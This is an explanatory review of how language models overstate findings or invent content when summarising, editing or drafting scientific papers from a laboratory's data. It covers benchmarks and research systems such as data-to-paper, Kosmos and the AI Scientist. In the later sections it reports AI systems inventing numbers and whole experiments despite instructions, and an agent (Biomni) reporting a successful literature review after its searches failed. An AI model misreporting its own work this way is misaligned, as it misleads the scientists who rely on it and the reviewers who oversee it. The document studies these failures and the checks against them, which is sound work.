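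More recent models can do well on a simple version of the problem. Dilmegani's *HALC-Bench* tested whether models invent evidence for a metric that is absent from a long document. The results, updated in August 2026, cover 204 questions. Claude Fable 5, working as an agent, never invented evidence, while GPT-5.5 scored 98.1% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 96.6%.

Claude Opus 4.8 scored only 81.4%, although it had declined more than half of the requests for references in Topaz's test. How often a model abstains evidently depends on the task, so a laboratory cannot infer it from the model's behaviour on other tasks. These scores also do not show that GPT-5.5 would leave every gap in a Results section unfilled, because a question about one metric encourages invention less than a request for a finished section does.

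### Turning data into prose

Models seem particularly prone to error when writing from a table or a list of recorded properties. Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, used RAGTruth, a collection of answers in which people have marked the unsupported passages. The answers are summaries, replies to questions, or prose written from structured data. A trained detector flagged 916 of 2,700 answers as containing hallucinations. Of these, 578 (63%) were prose from structured data, though such prose makes up a smaller share of the whole collection.

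One answer described a restaurant's ambiance as "classy and casual, with upscale and trendy elements". When the researchers had another model correct the sentence against the source data, it kept only "classy and casual". Apparently the data supported only those two descriptions.

A model could make the same mistake with a laboratory's sample sheet. Suppose the sheet has a column for each additive, with "yes" under glycerol and "no" under calcium. The model might write that the laboratory stored the enzyme with glycerol and calcium, because both words are in the sheet. Searching the sheet for either word would seem to confirm the sentence.

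The 63% figure is rough, because human annotators found no hallucination in about a fifth of the flagged answers, and the detector missed some answers that did contain hallucinations. RAGTruth's answers also come from models released in 2023, and current models probably make fewer such errors. But *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* describes a newer ranking that still tests prose written from data separately from summaries and answers to questions.

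### Deleting what the source does not support

Mulakkayala and colleagues also tried to remove unsupported statements automatically from the 916 flagged answers. Software split each answer into individual claims, and a model estimated the probability that the source supported each one. Claims below 50% were then deleted, replaced with a passage from the source, or rewritten.

Deletion removed the most unsupported content but kept only 64.3% of the text. Rewriting removed less of it and kept 80.1%. The size of the improvement depended heavily on which model judged the result. One judge flagged hallucinations in 91% of the answers before deletion and 65% afterwards, while another flagged them in 99% and 95%. Both judges flagged more of the original answers than human annotators, who found hallucinations in 81%.

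The main weakness was the check on individual claims. The checking model caught 86% of the unsupported claims that the researchers could compare with the human annotations. However, 60% of the claims it flagged did not overlap any passage that annotators had marked, so deleting flagged claims automatically would remove a good deal of sound text. The procedure also edited 83.5% of the answers in which annotators had found nothing wrong.

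A scientist could use the same check to mark claims for review instead of deleting them. In answers already suspected of containing errors, about two in five marked claims would be faulty, so all the marked claims are worth comparing with the source by hand.

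## Overstatement when a model summarises or edits a supplied text

A model can overstate the findings in a supplied text even when it uses only that text. For example, the laboratory's draft might contain this sentence: "In our samples, the lipase retained 96% of its activity after seven days at 4 °C, which suggests that refrigeration may help to preserve it." An invented but typical summary might read: "Lipases retain 96% of their activity at 4 °C. Refrigeration preserves them, and laboratories should store them cold."

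| Draft | Summary | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| "the lipase" | "Lipases" | One enzyme became a whole class |
| "retained" | "retain" | A past observation became a general fact |
| "may help to preserve" | "preserves" | The hedge disappeared |
| No advice | "should store them cold" | A finding became a recommendation |

The summary also omits the seven days. It cites no outside source, and both its numbers are in the draft, so it complies with a rule to use only supplied material.

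### Summaries of scientific papers

In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) measured how often models broaden a paper's conclusions. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models. Of these, 4,300 covered 200 abstracts from leading medical and general science journals, and 600 covered full medical articles.

Two researchers coded each text as "generalised" if its results included an unquantified statement about a whole category, a claim in the present tense, or a recommendation. These criteria correspond to every row of the table above except the lost hedge, so a summary could keep the word "may" and still count as generalised.

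The baseline was the original text, and many originals were already generalised. Among the 100 medical abstracts, 20% were. These are the shares for summaries of the same abstracts by the newer models:

| Model | Simple request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | not tested |
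| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

Asking for accuracy made generalised conclusions more likely in every model that received both requests, except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Across the models, it nearly doubled the odds of such a conclusion. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that telling a model not to introduce inaccuracies may cause them, much as people told not to think of an elephant will think of one, but they did not test this. The request also included nothing about tense, samples or recommendations, so a model could have applied it only to facts and figures.

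The study recommends Claude models because their summaries did not differ significantly from the originals, but this evidence is weaker than it sounds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate of 40% is twice that of the abstracts and only one percentage point below that of ChatGPT-4.5, which the study counts among the models that overgeneralise. Neither model's result is significant at the study's own corrected threshold.

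For the full articles, Peters and Chin-Yee could also compare the models' summaries with expert summaries of the same 100 papers, published in *NEJM Journal Watch*. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in how often they generalised. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the experts' summaries. The ratio of frequencies would be smaller. If 20% of the experts' summaries were generalised, for example, about 55% of the models' would be. The experts were writing for other doctors, and a university press office might have done worse.

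Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the broader conclusions were justified. Some of the changes they counted are slight, such as "was associated" becoming "is associated", but others could affect treatment. For example, one abstract reported that weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients, without specifying a dose or time period.

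### Tests of newer models

The closest test of models from 2026 measured certainty instead of scope. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had models rewrite single sentences, of which 397 were scientific findings and 800 were observations from radiology reports. GPT-5.4 mini then judged whether the original or the rewrite expressed its main finding with greater certainty.

Five mostly small models changed the certainty of 37.5% to 64% of the scientific findings when asked only to paraphrase them. The researchers also tested larger models on two tasks, rewriting findings in the style of the *New York Times* and paraphrasing radiology reports. Subtracting the published increases from the totals gives the decreases:

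| Model | News: more certain | News: less certain | Radiology: more certain | Radiology: less certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 15% | 31% | 16% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32% | 24% | 17% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 50% | 20% | 16% | 3% |

In radiology, all three models raised certainty more often than they lowered it, but in news, GPT-5.4 lowered it more often than it raised it. A model's tendency to overstate therefore depends on the task, and a laboratory cannot assume that every new model exaggerates.

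The experiment most similar to Peters and Chin-Yee's used 500 academic abstracts and the five smaller models. Between 15% and 25% of the claims changed in certainty, and certainty rose 3 to 11 times as often as it fell. The researchers had not checked this version of their measure against human judgements, so they treat the result as preliminary.

Explicit instructions helped somewhat. When Belem and colleagues told the models to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the original certainty, the share of paraphrased findings that changed fell from 50.6% to 40.1%. Increases and decreases became about equally common, but many individual sentences were still wrong.

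The two studies had conflicting results on temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks each word. At a temperature of zero, Peters and Chin-Yee found 76% lower odds of generalised conclusions, while Belem and colleagues found more changes in certainty, mostly increases. They measured different errors in different models, so neither result is a safe basis for recommending a temperature.

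Repeated editing may increase overstatement. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the radiology sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. Most changes to the scientific findings, however, came in the first round.

### Making a paragraph more compelling

Scientists often ask a model to improve a paragraph that is already accurate. *Paper Pilot* tested this request on GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 with three invented paragraphs, each suitably hedged and accompanied by its data. The models were asked to make the paragraphs "more polished and compelling for a top-tier journal", with and without the paper's source-only rule.

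A revision counted as drift if it added a number missing from the data, added promotional or comparative words such as "dramatically" or "outperforms", or contained fewer hedging words than the original. Software did the counting:

| Model | Source-only rule | Promotional words added | Hedges removed | Revisions that drifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | No | 54 | 96 | 30 of 30 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Yes | 0 | 29 | 19 of 30 |
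| GPT-5.2 | No | 2 | 55 | 15 of 15 |
| GPT-5.2 | Yes | 0 | 11 | 9 of 15 |

Drift fell from 45 of 45 revisions to 28 of 45, a reduction of 38%, which *Paper Pilot* overstates as "halved". The number of removed hedges fell more sharply, by 74%, from 151 to 40. The drift rate does not reflect much of this improvement because it counts a revision that loses one hedge the same as one that loses four.

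Removing a hedge can be harmless, an improvement or an error. Deleting "possibly" from "the results may possibly suggest" changes almost nothing. Deleting "appeared to" from "the lipase appeared to retain 96% of its activity" is an improvement, because the laboratory measured the activity directly. Deleting "may" from "the protein may have unfolded" is an error, because nobody measured unfolding. The software counted all three kinds of deletion alike. It would also miss a change from "this lipase" to "lipases", which involves no hedge, number or promotional word.

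The published version of the rule does not mention hedges. A rule that told the model to keep them might work better, although Belem's results suggest it would not always work. The request also encouraged stronger claims, so a scientist who asks only for clearer sentences may see less drift. The benchmark shows that drift can be common, but it covered only three paragraphs and two models, so it gives little idea of the usual rate.

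### Edits requested as grammar-only

Asking only for grammar corrections should be safer. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) reports a nearly 70% increase in neutral essay responses, but this increase did not come from grammar edits. *No. 024*, a September 2026 issue of a newsletter on AI in science, mistakenly attributed it to grammar-only edits (Torres, 2026).

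In one trial, 100 people wrote essays on whether money leads to happiness. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among those who had a model write much of their essay than among those who had no access to a model. The researchers assigned access at random, but participants chose how heavily to use the model. People without a strong opinion may have been more willing to let it write for them.

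Abdulhai and colleagues separately tested grammar edits on 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students had written in 2021. They asked GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Claude Haiku model to revise the essays under several instructions, including one to fix surface errors without changing the content. They then used software to represent each essay's meaning as a list of numbers and measure how far each revision had moved from the original. The students' own revisions shifted the meaning slightly and in many directions, whereas the models' revisions shifted it further and mostly in the same direction, even when the instruction covered only grammar.

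One student had written that the advantages of self-driving cars did not outweigh the disadvantages, so "perhaps America is not ready". Claude's grammar edit reversed the comparison, so that the disadvantages did not outweigh the advantages. It also deleted "perhaps", which made the conclusion firmer even though the premise now counted against it.

The main experiment does not isolate grammar edits, because the prompts also included an expert's feedback on each essay. That feedback could include requests for better evidence or reasoning, which a model cannot meet without changing the content. Changes in style may also affect the measure, which cannot show whether a claim became stronger.

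Student essays are an imperfect substitute for papers. They argue for an opinion and don't have to match any data, so they resemble a discussion section more than a results section. Even when asked for minimal edits, the models cut pronouns by 31% to 56%. This might still matter in papers, because deleting "we found that" can turn a report of one experiment into a general statement.

### Edits that weaken a claim

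In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined the opposite error, unsupported qualification. They gave 12 models 77 paragraphs from real computer science papers that predate ChatGPT. When asked only to polish a paragraph, none of the models used more unsupported qualifications than the original. This result does not show how often polishing strengthens a claim.

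When asked to make a paragraph hold up under peer review, GPT-6 Astra softened 38% of the authors' claims and retracted 7.9%, while Claude Opus 5.5 softened 12% and retracted 0.4%. In one case, a paper's readability scores showed that one set of summaries was simpler than another, but GPT-6 Astra, which had seen only the paragraph and not the scores, wrote that the degree of simplification had not been established.

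But many of the changes were improvements. Two doctoral students checked 58 claims against the full papers, using rewrites in which GPT-6 Astra had tried to address a reviewer's likely concerns. They agreed that the model had changed 48 of the claims, that 28 of those changes were warranted, and that 10 were unnecessary. Every change to a claim that both students considered overstated was warranted. Scientists should therefore check a weakened claim against the results before restoring the original wording.

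### Comparing claims with their source

Checks on references and numbers miss overstatement because an overstated claim can cite a real reference and a correct number. A search for contradictions misses it too, since "refrigeration preserves lipases" does not contradict a report that one lipase kept 96% of its activity. In *SciZoom* (2026), a set of tests for scientific summaries, longer and shorter versions contradicted each other at most 0.4% of the time. Human raters judged 91.7% of 223 model-written statements of papers' contributions fully supported and the other 8.3% partly supported, the category where an overstatement would usually fall.

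A better check compares each claim in the new text with the same claim in the source. Liao and colleagues listed the claims in each original paragraph and had a model mark each as kept, strengthened, weakened, limited to the tested settings, retracted or dropped. A laboratory could do the same after each round of editing and read only the claims that had changed. It should compare every version with the original, because small changes can accumulate.

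Showing a judge both texts together helps it detect changes in certainty. Belem and colleagues found that older software, which scored each text separately, gave nearly everything a high certainty score and missed small shifts. They therefore had their judge compare the two texts directly, and repeated each comparison with the order reversed. The judge's verdicts were closer to the average human opinion than a typical individual's were.

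Specific questions are also easier to answer consistently than general ones. People agreed only weakly about which of two texts was more certain (0.25 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Peters and Chin-Yee's coders, who looked for particular features such as tense and missing quantities, agreed more closely (0.79 to 0.95 on a similar scale). A scientist could check whether a summary names the same sample as the original, keeps the past tense and the hedges, and adds no advice.

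These comparisons detect a change but cannot determine whether the evidence justifies it. Liao's group tried to automate that judgement by giving a model a sheet of each paper's methods and results. Two doctoral students reviewed 12 claims that the model had labelled overstated or contradicted, and none of the labels had both students' agreement. Whether "lipases" is a fair description depends on how many lipases the laboratory tested, so the person checking the sentence needs the study's records as well as the earlier draft.

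## Systems that write papers from a laboratory's own data

In the experiments above, people gave a model finished results or text to write about. Some systems instead give the model a dataset, and it writes code to analyse the data and then drafts a paper about the results. Because the numbers come from code, software can trace each one to its origin and reject any it cannot trace. Tracing does not show whether the analysis was right or whether the text interprets it correctly.

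### From a dataset to a paper

Ifargan, Hafner and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous LLM-driven research from data to human-verifiable research papers*, describe data-to-paper, a system built mainly at the Technion in Israel. The user supplies a dataset and a description of its contents, and may also set the research goal. The system then takes about an hour to write a paper:

1. The model writes code to explore the data, and software runs the code.
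2. If the user has not set a goal, the model searches the literature and proposes a goal and hypotheses.
3. The model plans statistical tests and writes the analysis code. Software runs it and sends any errors back to the model for correction.
4. The model writes code that turns the output into tables.
5. The model searches the literature again and writes the paper one section at a time.

Each step is a separate conversation that contains only the earlier results it needs, because irrelevant material can lead a model to hallucinate. The system checks the model's work against fixed rules, and at some steps a second model reviews it. The references come from an index of publications, with rules to block any the model recalls from memory.

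These precautions did not work with every model. Ifargan and colleagues gave two models the same description of a health survey and asked each ten times for a research goal. GPT-3.5 used only variables that were in the survey. In all ten attempts, Llama 2 added variables or other information that the survey did not contain.

### How the system links numbers to code

Before the model writes the Results section, software labels every number in the tables. The model must attach the matching label to each number it uses. If a number is not in the tables, the model writes a formula and an explanation, and the software does the calculation. With the enzyme table, the model would enter 100 × 48/50 and explain that this is the percentage of activity retained, and the software would print 96.

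The software then checks that every number has a link and that each link leads to the right label. If a value is missing, the model must write "[unknown]", and the software abandons the whole run when it finds this placeholder. This rule is stricter than the source-only rule in *Paper Pilot*, which leaves a gap for the author to fill.

A reader can click a number in the finished paper to find the table it came from, then the output file behind the table, then the lines of code that produced the file. If the number was calculated, the first click leads to the formula.

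A reading for 50 °C would fail this check because the enzyme table has no value at that temperature to link to. A real number attached to the wrong condition can still pass, as in the *Paper Pilot* benchmark, but here a reader who followed the link would see the mistake.

### Error rates with and without human help

Ifargan and colleagues tested the system on four public datasets and checked its papers by hand. For two of the datasets, the system chose its own research questions. For the other two, the researchers gave it the goal of a published study to see whether it would reach the same conclusions.

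| Task | Human comments | Papers with serious errors |
|---|---|---|
| Own questions about a health survey | None | 1 of 5 |
| Own questions about Twitter use in the US Congress | None | 1 of 5 |
| Effect of a policy change in newborn care | None | 1 of 10, plus 1 with a lesser error |
| Predicting breathing-tube depth in children, full comparison of methods | None | 9 of 10 |
| The same task with fewer methods to compare | None | 10–20% |
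| The full comparison again | Two or three sentences per run | 0 of 3 |

In the ten papers on the model's own questions, every table matched the output of the analysis. Two of the papers had serious errors. In one, the model hallucinated when it set its goal, which led it to draw conclusions beyond the scope of a correct analysis. In the other, the analysis itself was wrong, so the claims about party affiliation and Twitter use had no basis. Some of the other papers overstated their novelty or cited unsuitable references.

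The full comparison of methods for predicting tube depth needed more rounds of correction than the simpler versions, and Ifargan and colleagues suggest that users could treat a high number of rounds as a sign that a task is too complex. The brief human comments usually concerned the code. Three good papers in a row would be very unlikely if the error rate were still 90%, so the comments almost certainly helped. But the people commenting had a published study to compare with, which a laboratory with new data would not have.

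The rates for simpler tasks are rough, since two errors in ten papers are compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 56%. The researchers had also used trial runs to find and reword unclear descriptions of the data, so a laboratory's first attempt might go worse. But the system used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and current models would probably handle the complex task better.

The researchers added the number links only after they had produced the papers that received no human comments. The study therefore shows that linking is possible but does not measure how many errors linking prevents.

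### Accuracy of statements from data, literature and synthesis

Edison Scientific's Kosmos also starts with a user's dataset and a research objective. It runs for up to 12 hours, analysing data and searching the literature in parallel. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) report in *Kosmos* that an average run executes 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers. Every statement in the system's reports cites a paper or a notebook that contains the analysis.

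Mitchener and colleagues took 102 statements from three reports and sorted them by origin. Experts then tried to confirm each statement with their own analysis or literature search. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| Origin of the statement | Statements | Confirmed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 55 | 47 | 85.5% |
| Literature | 28 | 23 | 82.1% |
| Synthesis of the two | 19 | 11 | 57.9% |
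| All | 102 | 81 | 79.4% |

The difference in accuracy between data and literature statements is negligible, since one more confirmed literature statement would have removed it. Synthesis statements were much less accurate, although that estimate is based on only 19 statements. If Kosmos had reported only what it found in the user's data, it would have avoided 13 of its 21 errors but omitted 34 statements that the experts confirmed. About one in seven of the remaining statements would still have been wrong.

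Restricting a system to a laboratory's data can therefore remove its least reliable statements, but a discussion section needs those statements. The restriction does not reduce errors in the analysis. The test does not show how many of the 21 errors were hallucinations, because an expert who handled the data differently, for example by excluding an unusual sample, might get a different result even if Kosmos had reported its own analysis faithfully. The experts also did not see the code or papers that Kosmos cited, so the test does not show whether those citations supported the statements.

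In one study of mouse brains, Kosmos interpreted correct measurements too confidently. It analysed how cooling changed the levels of small molecules, and its estimates for the 15 most important ones were almost identical to those of the scientists who had collected the data. Kosmos concluded that the cooled brains were recycling the building blocks of DNA and RNA rather than making new ones. Mitchener and colleagues point out that the data could not show this, because they gave the amounts at one moment, and answering that question required measuring production over time.

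### Invented results in systems that run experiments

The Japanese company Sakana built the AI Scientist to propose machine-learning experiments, run them and write papers about them. Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) tested it independently in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*. They used GPT-4o as the underlying model and asked for ways to reduce the energy use of recommender systems, which suggest films and other products. They supplied working code, a set of film ratings and two ideas, and the AI Scientist proposed ten more.

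Five of the 12 experiments failed because of coding errors. The AI Scientist wrote papers about the other seven, and four of those papers contained incorrect or hallucinated numbers, including wrong settings and performance scores. Beel and colleagues do not say how many of these numbers were invented and how many were copied incorrectly. A system of links like data-to-paper's could catch both kinds of error, because the experiments had produced the correct values.

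The AI Scientist also includes an automated reviewer, which recommended rejecting all seven papers. Its reviews included some valid concerns, such as the use of a single small dataset, but did not identify the flawed results or missing sections.

A later version, AI Scientist v2, has also reported scores that do not match its code. *ScientistOne* (2026) introduces another research system and compares it with four others by re-running their code. AI Scientist v2's reported scores matched the results in only 5 of 12 papers, while ScientistOne's matched in all 12. A mismatch does not prove that a system invented its scores. A system called ARC also matched in only 5 of 12 papers, but because of missing program files, a different version of the scoring software and random variation.

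Systems can also describe experiments that never took place. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) describes several such cases in the output of Jr. AI Scientist, a system that extends an existing machine-learning paper, even though the model had been told not to include nonexistent results. The invented experiments often appeared in secondary analyses rather than the main results, so reviewers could easily miss them. Linking numbers to their source would not catch an invented experiment described without numbers, as in "removing glycerol made no difference".

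A system sometimes continues after a step has failed. *An AI Co-Data-Scientist for Prioritizing Candidate Biomarkers from Wearable Sensor Data* (2026) compares a system called CoDaS with three older ones. One reviewer found that Biomni, a research agent for biology, had reported a successful literature review after its searches failed. Another found that Biomni had claimed strong biomarkers (measurable signs of disease) while its tables were empty. The reviewers flagged 51 problems across the three older systems and three for CoDaS, but these comparisons come from CoDaS's developers.

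### Questions about a laboratory's results

LmRaC (Craig and Drăghici, 2024) answers questions instead of writing whole papers. It combines articles from PubMed with a user's protocols, notes and measurements. GPT-4o rates each retrieved paragraph for usefulness, and only those that score at least 7 out of 10 go into the prompt for the answer. The prompt forbids the model to use anything else. For measurements, the model calls a program that fetches the values from the laboratory's files, so it does not have to find them in a long document.

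In one example, a user asked LmRaC about a family of genes in a colorectal cancer study. It listed how much each gene's activity had changed, summarised what the literature reported about the genes, and suggested that blocking two of them could slow tumours. The activity changes came from the experiment, but the treatment suggestion depended on other researchers' work, because measuring a gene's activity does not show what blocking it would do.

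Craig and Drăghici write that their design comes close to eliminating hallucination, but they report no error rate. To test whether GPT-4o's trained knowledge leaked into the answers, they added false information to the supplied material. A system passes this test if it repeats the false information. This is correct behaviour for a system meant to use only its sources, but it is dangerous when a record is wrong, and the developers warn users not to add misinformation.

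Users can also save LmRaC's answers as material for later questions. This helps the system connect new results with earlier findings, but a mistake in a saved answer can then become a source for later answers.

### Products connected to laboratory records

Several companies now sell models that work with scientific data. In May 2026, SelectScience's *Sapio Sciences integrates Claude Cowork to enhance AI‑driven lab informatics* (2026) announced a connection between Anthropic's Claude Cowork and an electronic laboratory notebook. Scientists can use Claude to search and analyse their records and to take actions in the notebook. If those actions include writing entries, a model's mistake could enter the records that later drafts rely on.

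Anthropic released a more specialised product, Claude Science, in June 2026. It writes and runs analysis code and can read folders the user selects. According to Anthropic's *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists, is now available* (2026), each figure comes with its code, a description of how Claude made it and the full message history. Anthropic also keeps every saved version of a file unchanged, so a scientist can see which code produced which version.

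A separate agent reviews Claude's work. Anthropic's *The reviewer* lists the problems this agent looks for, including results that Claude reported without running the analysis, values that do not match their source file, and citations that do not support a claim. The agent compares the claims with the record of what ran. It does not repeat the analysis or judge whether the method suited the research question. On the cheapest plan that includes Claude Science, automatic review is off until the user turns it on.

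Anthropic's reviewer model checks more than data-to-paper's links, which apply only to numbers. But the links rely on fixed software rules that produce the same result every time, while the reviewer is a model and can make mistakes. Anthropic's *Claude Science* states that the reviewer reduces errors without eliminating them. None of these documents gives an error rate, with or without the reviewer.

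Early users thought the records were useful. For *Early Verdicts on Claude Science*, Mackenzie interviewed three scientists, at least two of whom had received early access from Anthropic. Jerome Lecoq, a neuroscientist at the Allen Institute, said the product recorded how it derived each fact in a literature review. It still made occasional mistakes, so his team had to check the reviews carefully. He also thought models had not learned to doubt data as scientists do.

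OpenAI's Rosalind Workbench, which is in research preview, started with tools for analysing genetic sequencing data. According to OpenAI's *Rosalind*, the user approves the analysis plan, follows the run, and inspects quality measures and saved outputs. OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* (2026) describes a sequencing plugin that records how it filtered and labelled cells and reports obstacles such as missing software. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* says that connecting a model to a laboratory's internal data may require custom work.

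OpenAI publishes scores for GPT-Rosalind, a model that scientists can use with these tools, but these scores are not hallucination rates. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the model solved 21.6% of the problems in GeneBench, a test of long genomic analyses. An OpenAI employee told R&D World that GPT-5.5 graded the answers against criteria written by experts. The failures could include poor methods and calculation errors as well as made-up information. OpenAI has since released a newer version, GPT-6 Rosalind Research, which may do better. Still, GPT-Rosalind-5.5 failed most of these hard problems, and even a fully recorded analysis can be wrong.

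R&D World reports that drug companies doing regulated work often have a model write code to convert data instead of having the model convert the data directly. The companies can test the code once and then run it many times with identical results. Phylo, which sells a version of Biomni, likewise advises users to reproduce key calculations independently before publication. Phylo's *Ask a second agent to critique a completed Biomni response* adds that the company's automated review does not replace expert review.

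### Faulty records

Suppose a technician swapped the labels on the enzyme samples stored at 25 °C and 37 °C. The table would wrongly show that the enzyme kept 40% of its activity at 25 °C and 80% at 37 °C. A model that followed every rule would report these figures accurately and link each one to the right cell. It might also suggest why the enzyme seemed more stable at the higher temperature.

A model with broader knowledge might notice that the pattern is unusual, so a rule that forbids it to use that knowledge could leave an error in the data unnoticed. A laboratory can avoid this by asking the model to list surprising values separately, without changing them in the draft.

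Published papers can also contain errors. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (2026) describes an agent that turned a published model of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, into software. The original paper had left out a term for tritium that escapes as damage in the surrounding material heals. The agent copied the omission, so the software overestimated how much tritium stayed trapped. Human review and extensive testing revealed the error, which automated checks alone had not caught.

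In a second case, the researchers asked the agent to read measurements from a graph. It captured some of the trends but ignored some data points and made up others. A laboratory that digitises old figures in this way could add invented results to its records before anyone starts writing, and later checks against those records would not catch them.

### A wrong analysis, accurately reported

One of the AI Scientist's papers was about cross-validation, in which researchers test a model repeatedly on different parts of a dataset. The usual method fixes the number of rounds in advance. A newer method, called e-fold, is meant to save energy by using fewer rounds. The AI Scientist planned to compare versions with two, three, four and five rounds, but its code always used two. The AI Scientist also failed to re-run the usual method for comparison.

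The results made e-fold look more accurate than the usual method. Beel and colleagues note that this is impossible, because e-fold can save energy but cannot improve performance. Tracing the paper's numbers to the code would confirm that they came from an experiment. To realise that the experiment was invalid, a reader would have to read the code or know what e-fold can do.

A reviewer in the CoDaS study found another kind of invalid analysis, label leakage, in the output of a system named Data Science Agent. Label leakage occurs when the information used to make a prediction already contains the answer. For example, a laboratory might define "unstable" samples as those that have lost more than half their activity by day 7, and then use the day 7 readings to predict which samples are unstable. The predictions would be perfect but useless, and the claim that the laboratory could predict instability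 would be false even though every number was real.

### Selective reporting

A paper can also mislead by leaving out results. Data-to-paper produces a different analysis each time it runs, even on the same dataset. Ifargan and colleagues warn that dishonest users could exploit this for p-hacking, which means trying many analyses and reporting only those that happen to be statistically significant.

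Suppose a laboratory tests 20 unrelated hypotheses, all of them false. At the usual threshold of 0.05, each has a 5% chance of appearing significant. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If one does and the laboratory publishes only that result, the paper can contain accurate numbers, working links and genuine references, but readers will not know about the other 19 tests.

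Selective reporting can happen without dishonesty when a scientist keeps asking a model to try another approach until the results look interesting. Beel and colleagues recommend that AI-generated studies include logs of every prompt, code change and abandoned run. These logs help only if they cover the whole project, because a log of the final run alone would omit the earlier attempts. A laboratory can also write down its main hypothesis and analysis plan before it gives the data to a model.

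### Claims that the data cannot support

Much of a paper is about things the laboratory did not measure. The introduction of the enzyme paper might state that industry uses lipases in detergents, and the discussion might compare the results with those of other groups. The storage table supports neither. A model restricted to the laboratory's data must leave these statements out or mark where they are missing.

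Claims of novelty are particularly risky, because a laboratory's own results cannot show whether anyone else has already found the same thing. The AI Scientist labelled all 12 ideas in Beel's test as novel, although several were established methods. One was e-fold cross-validation, which the researchers had given the system. The system had searched Semantic Scholar, but its paper cited none of the articles there that used that name for the method. A scientist who wants to write "we show for the first time" therefore has to search beyond the supplied papers, and even a careful search can miss earlier work.
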